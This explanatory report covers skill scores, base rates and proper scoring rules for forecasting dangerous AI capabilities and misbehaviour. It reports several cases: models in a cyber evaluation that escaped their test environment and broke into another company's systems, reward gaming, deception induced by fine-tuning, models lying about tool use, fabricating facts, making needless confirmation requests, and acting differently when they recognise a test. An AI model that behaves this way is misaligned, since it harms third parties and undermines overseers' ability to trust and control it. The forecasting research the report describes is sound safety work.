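# Skill scores and base rates in predicting dangerous AI capabilities

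## What the tools predict and why they are compared with a base rate

AI developers and outside researchers build tools that forecast dangerous properties of AI systems, such as whether the next model will be able to mount a serious cyberattack, when an ability will appear during training, or how often a released model will deceive its users. These forecasts can be right most of the time and still provide no information beyond the *base rate*, which is how often the predicted outcome occurs in a defined group of cases. If one training dataset in five makes a model worse, a person who has never opened any of the datasets can give each one a one-in-five chance and get the overall frequency right. Meteorologists ran into this problem in the 1880s. They responded by comparing a forecaster's results with those of a simple rule or of chance, and giving credit only for the improvement, which they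 came to call *skill*.

### Dangerous capabilities and the need for warning

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, such as a would-be attacker's lack of expertise. AI companies set thresholds for such capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one at systems that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a "Critical" level for cyberattack, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

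Automated AI research is a third example. Anthropic counts its threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. Because expected progress counts, the definition includes a forecast.

Developers want warning because safeguards take time to build. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had concluded that the model did meet the threshold (*Path to Astra*). Warning just before release would have come too late for some of the risk, because training and testing capable models inside the company carries growing risks of its own, as OpenAI's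 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains. In July, OpenAI models undergoing an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. A reliable forecast before training would have left time to put controls in place first.

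Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to warn the company if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The *lead time* of a warning, the interval between the warning and the event, must therefore be at least as long as the gap between two assessments.

### Five things to predict

Whether a model will cross a threshold is a yes-or-no question, so the natural forecast is a probability. Other forecasts predict a number, such as a future model's test score. OpenAI's models scored 27% in August 2025 and 76% in November on a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves breaking into practice systems, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A forecaster in August could have tried to predict the November score from the August one.

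Predicting when a model will acquire a capability is a separate task. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting point, and tried to forecast the training step at which each would acquire induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

Some forecasts concern how a model behaves after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in real ChatGPT conversations. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and deceiving the user about the use of tools. Other forecasts concern the effects of training data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether fine-tuning a given model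 on a given dataset (training it further on a small, specialised collection of examples) would make a particular failure, such as deception or flattery, significantly more common. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure.

Thresholds, test scores and the timing of abilities are mostly matters of *capability*, what a system can do when someone tries to get it to. This report treats the frequency of misbehaviour and the effects of training data as matters of *propensity*, what a system tends to do. The two don't always go together. CSIS points out that a model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous without being misaligned, and that a model may break rules in a misguided attempt to be helpful.

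Capability and propensity also require different measurements. A capability test has to draw out a model's best performance, so Google adds supporting software and extra computation in its tests. A propensity test has to resemble ordinary use, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

Forecasts of abilities and forecasts of habits are scored the same way, by comparing each forecast with a record of what happened. Any error in the record carries over into the score. Chen and colleagues recorded outcomes by giving each model 200 multiple-choice questions per failure, before and after fine-tuning, and they treat the answers as a proxy for open-ended behaviour. A tool that predicts those answers well may predict behaviour in real conversations less well.

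### Four kinds of tool

**Extrapolation** extends past trends in training compute (the total computation used to train a model) and test results, which the research organisations Epoch AI and METR track, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes. A forecast can use release date instead of compute. *BRIDGE* (2026) plotted the length of task that the best models complete half the time against release date, and estimated that this length doubled about every six months.

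Such curves are based on little data. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found only seven systems with both an estimate of training compute and a METR measurement of task length. A smooth curve for general performance may also be of little use for predicting a single ability. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, developers can predict a model's overall training error from its scale, but the same approach fails for individual capabilities because of abrupt changes during training.

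If the internal components behind an ability form before the ability appears in a model's behaviour, monitoring them can give earlier warning than any behavioural test. Howe monitored a component that forms on the way to induction, and it reached the warning threshold a median of 975 training steps before induction appeared, or about 15% of the training run. The method requires an ability whose precursor researchers already understand. Howe's evidence also comes from small models and concerns induction, a much narrower ability than helping with weapons design.

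Williams and colleagues took anonymised conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. Studies of *uplift*, the extra harm a person can do with a model's help, can take months when they use human participants. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes fitting a regression that predicts the result for a new model from its scores on public benchmarks.

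Chen and colleagues had an AI auditor read the dataset. Its report yielded two ratings, of how coherently the data pushed a model towards the failure in question and how broadly it pushed towards misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical model combined these ratings with two more *features*, or measured inputs: the failure's base rate in earlier training runs, and how often the target model failed before fine-tuning. The base rate is therefore an input to the tool as well as a standard for judging it.

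**Human or AI forecasters.** Experts and language models can also give a probability by judgement. Chen and colleagues put their questions directly to 17 leading models, and most did little better than guessing. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), models forecast future benchmark results. Their forecasts varied widely for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions, especially when the test allowed tools.

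### The terms for judging a forecast

In Chen and colleagues' main test set, the failure appeared in about 22% of cases. This is the base rate for that set, and a different group of cases, such as one made up only of harmless datasets, would have a different base rate.

A *reference forecast* is the simple forecast that a tool must beat to show skill. Here it could be "22%" for every case. For a quantity that changes slowly, a better choice is often a *persistence forecast*, which repeats the last observed value. Williams and colleagues used one that assumed each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the preceding model. Their simulation came closer than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score over all 20 was no better. The simulation did better where rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but many rates had barely changed, and for those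 the persistence forecast was hard to beat.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives each of ten datasets a 30% chance of causing the failure, and three of them do, the forecasts are calibrated. Predicted rates can also be compared with observed ones. For "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward first seen in GPT-5.1, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2.

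*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the outcome occurs than to cases where it does not. A forecaster who says 22% every time is calibrated but has no discrimination, since harmful and harmless datasets get the same number. If the forecaster instead said 90% for every dataset that causes the failure and 80% for every dataset that does not, discrimination would be perfect, but the probabilities for the harmless datasets would be far too high.

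The usual measure of discrimination is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome ranks above a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. Suppose two harmful datasets received scores of 80% and 30%, and two harmless ones received 50% and 10%. Three of the four harmful-harmless pairs are in the right order and one (30% against 50%) is not, so the AUROC is 0.75.

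Chen and colleagues' tool reached an AUROC of 0.801, against 0.48 to 0.65 for leading models that answered directly. When the researchers gave the same four features to one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, it ranked the cases almost as well, at 0.785, but its probabilities were much worse calibrated. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the forecasts.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

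The percentage of correct forecasts, the most familiar measure, can rank a forecaster below someone who does no work. In *The Finley Affair*, Murphy (1996) reconstructs the classic case from the original papers. From March to May 1884, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. For each district and period, he stated whether conditions favoured tornadoes, and he counted these statements as forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado".

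| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that anyone could have said "no tornado" all 2,803 times, without looking at a weather map, and been right 98.2% of the time. That would have produced 51 errors, one for each tornado, while Finley made 95. Gilbert said the fallacy was to assume that forecasting a tornado and forecasting no tornado are equally difficult. The base rate of tornadoes was only 1.8%, so nearly all of Finley's correct forecasts were the easy "no tornado" kind.

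Finley's forecasts did have some skill. Gilbert calculated that 100 warnings scattered at random over the same occasions would correctly predict about two tornadoes, while Finley's 100 warnings correctly predicted 28. *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) reexamined the same table and also found real skill. Finley gave a warning before 55% of the tornadoes, and his *false-alarm rate*, the share of tornado-free occasions on which he gave a warning, was 2.6%. Those two figures give an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.5 for always predicting "no tornado".

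Most of his warnings were still wrong, as is common with rare events. Their *precision*, the share that turned out right, was 28%. Some of the 72 apparent false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported, since Finley himself considered his roughly 800 reporting stations too few for the territory. Stephenson adds that forecasts can have skill without having value, so Finley's may not have been useful to anyone.

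The same arithmetic applies to AI. In the cases that Chen and colleagues tested, the base rate of failure from fine-tuning was 22%, so a forecaster who always predicts no failure is right about 78% of the time. They therefore built a second test set in which half the cases had the failure, so that the same constant prediction scores 50%. Their tool scored 69.7% on this set, which is lower than 78% but shows that the tool can distinguish some of the cases with the failure from those without it.

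## How a skill score is calculated

Percentage correct, the measure Finley used, requires a yes-or-no forecast for each case. Most forecasting tools give a probability instead, and rounding both 35% and 10% down to "no" loses the difference between them. The Brier score and the log score preserve that difference because they are calculated from the probabilities themselves.

### The Brier score and the log score

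The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a tool gives a dataset a 35% chance of causing a failure. If the failure happens, the squared error is (1 − 0.35)² = 0.4225, and if it doesn't, the squared error is 0.35² = 0.1225. Lower scores are better, ranging from 0 for perfect forecasts to 1 for forecasts that are always certain and always wrong. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the score for rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so it is twice as large and runs from 0 to 2.

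The *log score* is the average negative logarithm of the probability that forecasts gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. With base-2 logarithms, the score is measured in bits. A forecast scores 1 bit if it gave 50% to what happened, 2 bits if it gave 25%, and 0 bits if it gave 100%.

The Brier score and the log score differ most for forecasts near 0% and 100%. A single forecast can add at most 1 to the sum of squared errors, but the log score has no upper limit. If a forecaster gives 0% to something that then happens, the penalty is infinite, and so is the forecaster's average. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared four sets of solar-flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but its log score was infinite, while Dublin's was 0.587. The paper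 quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who rejected the log score because it treats a wrong forecast of zero as "an unforgivable sin". His objection seems weaker when the rare outcome is dangerous, since a forecast of zero gives a developer no reason to prepare.

Either score can go into the same formula:

skill = 1 − (tool's score / reference's score)

A *skill score* is the share of the reference forecast's error that the tool removes. It is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for a tool as accurate as the reference, and negative for a less accurate one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives a more general version that also covers scores whose perfect value is not zero.

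The base rate is a natural reference because, as Brier showed, no other constant forecast scores as well. In his example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, and a constant 20% would have scored 0.44. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, which is a skill of 55% against the constant 30%. The doubling doesn't affect skill because it cancels in the ratio. Some forecasting problems call for a reference that is harder to beat than the base rate.

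### An invented example with 100 cases

Suppose a tool forecasts whether each of 100 datasets will cause a particular failure. Twenty of them cause it, so the base rate is 20%. The tool gives 40 datasets a probability of 35% and the other 60 a probability of 10%.

| Forecast | Cases | Failure | No failure | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 40 | 14 | 26 | 14 × 0.65² + 26 × 0.35² = 9.1 |
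| 10% | 60 | 6 | 54 | 6 × 0.90² + 54 × 0.10² = 5.4 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 80 | 14.5 |

The tool's Brier score is 14.5 / 100 = 0.145. If the forecast is 20% for every dataset, the squared errors add up to 20 × 0.8² + 80 × 0.2² = 16, which gives a Brier score of 0.160. The tool's skill score is 1 − 0.145 / 0.160, or 9.4%.

The base-rate forecast has a log score of 0.722 bits per case, and the tool has a log score of 0.655. Dividing the improvement of 0.067 bits by the base-rate forecast's 0.722 gives a skill score of 9.3%.

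The AUROC compares each of the 20 harmful datasets with each of the 80 harmless ones, which makes 1,600 pairs. The harmful dataset has the higher forecast in 14 × 54 = 756 pairs and the lower one in 6 × 26 = 156. The remaining 688 pairs are ties and each count as half. The AUROC is (756 + 344) / 1,600 = 0.69.

### Murphy's decomposition

Allan Murphy, who later reconstructed the Finley case, showed in 1973 that the Brier score is the sum of three parts with separate meanings. The derivation needs only school algebra. Take a group of cases that all received the same forecast *p*, and let *f* be the share of them in which the outcome occurred. Their average squared error is

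*f*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*)*p*² = (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*)

The term (*p* − *f*)² measures miscalibration and is zero when the forecast *p* equals the observed frequency *f*, but the term *f*(1 − *f*) remains.

Now average over all the groups, weighting each by its number of cases, and let *b* be the base rate in the whole set. Since *b* is the average of the *f* values, the average of *f*² equals *b*² plus the average of (*f* − *b*)². The average of *f*(1 − *f*) is therefore *b*(1 − *b*) minus the average of (*f* − *b*)². Putting the pieces together:

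Brier score = average of (*p* − *f*)² − average of (*f* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability* measures miscalibration, so a low value is good, despite the name. *Resolution* measures how far the observed frequencies in the groups lie from the base rate, and a high value is good. *Uncertainty* is the Brier score of someone who forecasts the base rate every time. It doesn't depend on the forecasts being scored, and it is largest, at 0.25, when the outcome occurs in half the cases.

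Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains reliability and resolution more intuitively by replacing each forecast with the frequency observed in its group. Reliability is how much this replacement improves the Brier score, and resolution is how much better the replacements score than the base rate. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that a class of scores, including the log score, can be split in the same way.

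In the invented example the forecasts match the observed frequencies exactly (14 of 40 is 35%, and 6 of 60 is 10%), so reliability is 0. Resolution is 0.4 × 0.15² + 0.6 × 0.10² = 0.015, and uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The Brier score is 0 − 0.015 + 0.16 = 0.145, as before.

When the reference is the base rate of the same cases, its Brier score is the uncertainty term, and the skill formula simplifies:

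skill = 1 − (reliability − resolution + uncertainty) / uncertainty = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

In the example, the skill score is 0.015 / 0.16 = 9.4%. A tool has positive skill only if its resolution is larger than its calibration error.

Real forecasts are rarely perfectly calibrated. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* works through 64 forecasts at five levels from 0% to 100%, where 30 of the 64 events happened. Reliability is 0.012, resolution 0.061 and uncertainty 0.249, which gives a Brier score of 0.199 and a skill of 20%. The log score for the same forecasts would be infinite, because two of the eight events forecast at 0% happened.

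Many tools give almost every case a different probability, so analysts sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–20% and 20–40%. After binning, the three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, though Siegert's subtraction method corrects this. Very narrow bins cause a worse problem, because with one case per bin, every observed frequency is 0 or 1 and resolution looks perfect however poor the tool is.

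### Why the same gain looks small on one scale and large on another

| Measure | Base rate for every case | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, if above 50% counts as "yes" | 80% | 80% |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.145 |
| Brier skill | 0 | 9.4% |
| Log score | 0.722 bits | 0.655 bits |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Highest risk given to any case | 20% | 35% |

All the tool's forecasts are below 50% and count as "no", so its percentage correct is no better than that of always forecasting "no". It has still found a group in which the failure rate is 1.75 times the base rate and 3.5 times the rate in the remaining cases.

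Skill looks small partly because it measures how close forecasts come to certainty. Moving from 20% to 35% is a large increase relative to 20%, but a perfect forecast would have moved to 100% for the harmful datasets and to 0% for the harmless ones. The risk ratio doesn't measure how far the forecast still is from those values.

Squaring shrinks the figure further. Suppose the tool separated the groups half as well, with failures in 27.5% of the upper group and 15% of the lower one. The upper group's excess risk would halve, from 75% above the base rate to 37.5% above it, and so would the AUROC's distance from 0.5, from 0.19 to 0.09. Skill would fall to a quarter, from 9.4% to 2.3%. Murphy (1988) split skill scores based on squared error into a term for the correlation between forecasts and outcomes and two terms for bias. Without bias, skill is the square of the correlation. The original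 tool's correlation with the outcome is 0.306, so its skill is 0.306², or about 0.094. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) identifies R², the share of variance explained in a regression, as the counterpart of skill for the data used to fit a model.

The gain also came entirely from the datasets that caused the failure, where the average squared error fell from 0.64 under the base rate to 0.54 under the tool. For harmless datasets it rose slightly, from 0.040 to 0.047, because the tool gave 26 of them a 35% probability of causing the failure. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) treats these two errors as basic measures because neither depends on how common the outcome is. The Brier score is the average of the two, weighted by the share of datasets in each group.

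The same gain in log score can look tiny per case and enormous in total. A gain of 0.067 bits means that the tool gave the actual outcome about 5% more probability than the base rate did, on a geometric average across cases. Over 100 independent cases the gains add up to 6.7 bits, which makes the full list of outcomes about 100 times as probable under the tool's forecasts as under the base rate. That ratio does not settle whether a real tool has skill, because the example favors the tool by making its forecasts match the frequencies exactly, and 100 cases may be too few to distinguish a 9.4% gain from luck. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) prefers the difference in bits to a ratio, because the gain in probability can't be calculated from a share of the possible bits alone.

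Wheatcroft also objects that a skill of 1 is often unattainable. If each dataset in the upper group had a 35% chance of causing the failure, and each in the lower group a 10% chance, no forecaster could expect to beat this tool's 9.4%. If the failures instead depend on something a better auditor could find in the data, that auditor could score much higher. The tool's score is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how much improvement is possible. Nor does it show how useful the forecasts are to someone deciding whether to use a dataset, which depends on the consequences of acting and of not acting.

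### What exaggerated probabilities do to the score

Now suppose the tool sorts the datasets into the same two groups but gives more extreme probabilities. The outcomes stay the same.

| Forecasts for the two groups | Reliability | Brier score | Brier skill | Log score (bits) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% and 10% | 0 | 0.145 | 9.4% | 0.655 | 0.69 |
| 50% and 5% | 0.011 | 0.156 | 2.8% | 0.699 | 0.69 |
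| 60% and 5% | 0.027 | 0.172 | −7.2% | 0.746 | 0.69 |
| 90% and 1% | 0.126 | 0.271 | −69% | 1.291 | 0.69 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.175 | 0.320 | −100% | infinite | 0.69 |

Resolution is 0.015 in every row because the groups don't change. Skill turns negative once the reliability term exceeds 0.015, between the second and third rows. When the tool forecasts 60% and 5%, a developer would get a better Brier score by forecasting 20% for every dataset, even though the tool ranks the datasets equally well in every row. When it forecasts 100% and 0%, its Brier score is twice that of the base rate.

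The AUROC stays at 0.69 because, as Dimitriadis and colleagues note, any strictly increasing change to the forecasts leaves the ROC curve unchanged. Readers therefore can't tell from a published AUROC whether a tool's probabilities beat the base rate. The table also illustrates Wheatcroft's warning against comparing skill measured with different scores. The Brier and log skill scores were nearly equal with calibrated forecasts, at 9.4% and 9.3%, but they are −7.2% and −3.4% with forecasts of 60% and 5%.

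Miscalibration is easier to fix than poor resolution. If a developer learns that "60%" from this tool means 35% and "5%" means 10%, relabelling the forecasts restores the full 9.4%. Zhu and Ebert, in a guide to checking weather forecasts, point out that statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution. A tool with a good AUROC and negative skill may therefore be worth keeping, but relabelling can't add skill to a calibrated tool with no resolution.

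However, the correction has to be estimated from cases other than the ones being scored. Siegert took 27 yearly forecasts of whether a European summer would be warmer than the previous one. Their skill against the base rate was 42%. Sorting the forecasts into five bins and replacing each with the observed frequency in its bin raised skill to 52%, while fitting a smooth curve raised it to 47%. Both corrections were fitted to the same 27 years they were scored on. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that this procedure overstates what recalibration can achieve.

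### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a worse one. The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper. For the Brier score, this follows from the identity behind Murphy's decomposition. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* but reports *p* expects a squared error of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* = *q*.

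Other reasonable-looking scores fail the test. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, give the example of the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome. Under that score, a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting 0% for anything less than 50% likely. In the 100-case example, the honest tool has an average distance of 0.29, while a forecaster who gives 0% to every dataset gets a better score of 0.20. Squaring the errors removes this advantage, because always giving 0% has a Brier score of 0.20, which is worse than the tool's 0.145. Percentage correct is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 35% gets the same expected score by reporting 1%.

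Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that the usual kind of proper score, an average over separate cases, cannot give all uninformed constant forecasts the same expected result. In the example, a constant forecast of 20% has a Brier score of 0.16 and a constant forecast of 50% has a score of 0.25. Measured against the constant 50%, the same tool would have a skill score of 42%, so a skill score means little unless its reference forecast is stated.

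### How a ratio can reward hedging

*Hedging* means reporting something other than one's real belief to get a better score. Dividing by a reference score can reward hedging, even when the underlying score is proper. The effect is strongest when an analyst calculates skill separately for each case and then averages the results. If the reference forecast is 20%, its squared error is 0.64 when the failure occurs and 0.04 when it doesn't. Dividing by these numbers makes a forecaster's squared error count 16 times as much when the failure doesn't occur as when it does, so the forecaster gains by giving very low probabilities to everything.

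The honest forecasts of 35% and 10% have an average skill of −10% when scored this way. If the forecaster reports 3% and 1% instead, the average skill rises to 70%. But these lower forecasts have a Brier score of 0.191, and their skill is −19% when calculated in the ordinary way over the whole set.

Calculating one ratio for the whole set, as in the formula above, removes most of the problem. If the reference is the base rate of the same cases, the denominator still depends on how many outcomes happen to occur. When an uncommon outcome occurs less often, the denominator is smaller and errors count for more, so forecasters gain slightly by reporting probabilities a little lower than they believe. In *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts* (1973), Murphy found that the case-by-case version could encourage considerable hedging. The whole-set version encouraged only modest hedging,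 which decreased as the set grew, and the score was approximately strictly proper from about 100 forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery also conclude that skill scores are generally improper, but that the Brier version becomes proper as the number of independent forecasts grows.

A forecaster who believes that each of 100 independent cases has a 20% chance would maximize expected skill by reporting about 19.4%, but the gain over reporting 20% is only about 0.03 of a percentage point. If the reference probability comes from earlier data, the denominator of the whole-set ratio is constant and the skill score is fully proper, as Jolliffe and Stephenson explain.

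Hedging matters when someone can adjust the forecasts to raise the score, as can forecasters competing for a prize and developers who train a tool on its skill score or use that score to choose among many versions. It matters most when they average skill over single cases or small groups, such as the six or seven models in one product line. Hedging can't affect forecasts that were fixed before anyone chose the score, but small sets still distort the ratio. Wheatcroft showed that if two forecasters are equally accurate and their errors follow a bell curve, the expected skill of one against the other is −2 / (*N* − 2) for *N* forecasts. That is −2% with 100 forecasts and −11% with 20. The plain difference between their scores has no such bias. A developer can avoid both problems by training and selecting tools on the Brier or log score, then calculating skill once at the end, over the whole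 set and against a reference fixed in advance.

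## Choosing the reference forecast

In the 100-case example, replacing the base rate with a constant 50% as the reference raised the tool's skill from 9.4% to 42%, so a developer can get an impressive figure just by choosing a weak reference. According to *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, meteorologists generally agree that the reference should be the most accurate naive method. The most accurate method varies with the quantity being forecast.

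### What each reference tests

The WMO, the UN's weather agency, lists random chance, persistence and climatology as the usual reference forecasts. Climatology is the long-run average for a place and season, so it is the meteorologist's version of a base rate.

A constant 50% forecast represents complete ignorance about a yes-or-no question and is easy to beat. Someone who forecasts 20% for all 100 datasets in the example has a skill of 36% against it (1 − 0.16 / 0.25) without looking at any of them. The 50% reference is hard to beat only when about half the cases have the outcome, as in Chen and colleagues' second test set, where the base rate is 50%.

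To beat the historical base rate, a forecasting tool needs information that past frequencies don't contain, about either the individual case or a change in the overall frequency.

The latest value of a repeatedly measured quantity may predict the next value better than the average does. Suppose a failure rate fluctuates around a fixed average with variance *V*, and successive values have a correlation of *r*. Forecasting the average gives an expected squared error of *V*. Forecasting the last value gives 2*V*(1 − *r*), which is smaller only if *r* is above 0.5. A mixture that puts weight *r* on the last value and the rest on the average gives *V*(1 − *r*²), which is smaller than both when *r* is between 0 and 1. At *r* = 0.5, the two simple forecasts tie and the mixture's expected squared error is 25% lower. According to *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards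 of reference*, meteorologists had known for about 30 years that such mixtures do better but rarely used them as references.

Persistence is too easy to beat as a reference for anything that grows steadily. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every six months, as *BRIDGE* estimated, a one-year persistence forecast is too low by a factor of four, and a tool can beat it just by allowing for growth. The reference should instead be a continuation of the trend, because a tool that beats the trend has anticipated a speed-up or a slowdown.

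The last candidate is a one-feature model, such as a regression of the outcome on training compute or on a single test score. It is a good reference for complicated forecasting tools, because beating it means the tool's other features improve the forecast.

### Base rates known in advance and base rates computed afterwards

According to EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for weather forecasters, a reference is usually a forecast that was available without effort or special knowledge. The 20% in the 100-case example doesn't qualify because it is the frequency in the same cases the tool was forecasting, and nobody could have calculated it until the outcomes were known.

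Suppose earlier datasets had caused the failure only 10% of the time. The Brier score of a constant forecast is the uncertainty term plus the squared difference between the forecast and the actual base rate, so a constant forecast of 10% would have scored 0.16 + (0.10 − 0.20)² = 0.170. Against this reference, the tool's skill rises from 9.4% to 14.7%. The tool's Brier score is 0.025 lower than the reference's, with 0.015 of that coming from telling datasets apart and 0.010 from getting the overall level right.

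Predicting the overall failure rate correctly is a real achievement if the tool detected that failures were becoming more common. It means much less if the developers fitted the tool to recent data and took the reference from old data, since anyone could have averaged the recent data. The reference should therefore use everything that was available to the tool's developers. The base rate computed afterwards is a stricter reference, because no constant forecast can beat it, and it gives credit only for telling cases apart. Publishing the skill scores against both references shows how much of the skill comes from predicting the overall rate.

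Some weather services set the reference forecast by rule. The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, publishes verification rules that make climatology the standard reference for single-value seasonal forecasts, so a forecaster can't choose one that is easier to beat.

### Which cases to count

Every base rate is a rate within some group, and a single case belongs to many groups. For example, a developer about to fine-tune a model on medical data may want to know the chance that it will become deceptive. The developer could calculate the rate among all earlier fine-tuning runs, only those with medical data, only those on this model, or only those in which someone tested for deception. These rates may differ widely, and statistics has no general rule for choosing among them. Statisticians call this the *reference class problem*.

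Narrow groups resemble the new case more closely but contain less data. Even Chen and colleagues' large benchmark has only about 18 questions on average for each combination of model and kind of failure. If the true rate is 22%, an estimate from 18 independent cases has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A broad group gives a more stable estimate, but one that may not fit any particular case. It can also make a tool look better than it is, because the tool can raise its skill score just by recognising which kind of failure a question is about.

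A sensible choice is the narrowest group whose rate someone could estimate reliably without the tool. If the narrow group is small, a weighted average of its rate and the broader group's rate is a reasonable compromise. The developer should choose the group before scoring anything, because afterwards they could easily find one that makes the tool look good.

### How OpenAI tested its deployment simulation

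Williams and colleagues forecast misbehaviour with a simulation in which a new model continues earlier ChatGPT conversations. They compared the simulation with two reference forecasts and got very different results. They drew the conversations at random from recent traffic. An AI grader checked each new reply for every kind of misbehaviour, and the share of flagged replies was the forecast. After release, the same grader checked real replies to measure the actual rate.

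OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded business accounts, coding traffic and conversations with attached files, so its rates describe only part of OpenAI's usage. GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% and 5.4%), compared with almost 100% of traditional evaluations.

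For the first three models, the researchers made their forecasts in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts in 20 categories on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

The first reference was a persistence forecast, which reused the previous model's rate in the same category. The second was a one-feature model based on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. For each of nine categories of forbidden content, the researchers fitted a line relating the test result to the real rate, both on logarithmic scales, and used it to forecast the rate for GPT-5.4. Each line used data from only three earlier models.

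The researchers scored all forecasts by negative log-likelihood, the log score applied to every graded reply. To avoid infinite penalties, they added half a case to each count so that no forecast was exactly zero.

### The results against each reference

The simulation beat the challenging-prompts estimates in 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 0.047. To calculate the p-value, the researchers took the difference in score for each category and averaged the differences under all 512 possible combinations of plus and minus signs. In 24 of those combinations, the average favoured the simulation at least as much as the actual average did.

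The challenging-prompts estimates were a weak reference forecast, however. Nearly all of the simulation's net advantage over them came from three categories, including non-violent wrongdoing, where the challenging-prompts estimate was 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 11.4. The published rates also show that using the previous model's rate as the forecast would have achieved about 95% of the simulation's improvement over the challenging-prompts estimates. The result still matters to OpenAI, which uses challenging prompts in its launch decisions and now has a better way to estimate real rates.

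The simulation predicted better than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). A few common behaviours largely determined that average, because the log score gives a proportional error more weight when the behaviour is frequent.

| Cases per 100,000 replies | Previous rate (GPT-5.2) | Simulation | Actual rate (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
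| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
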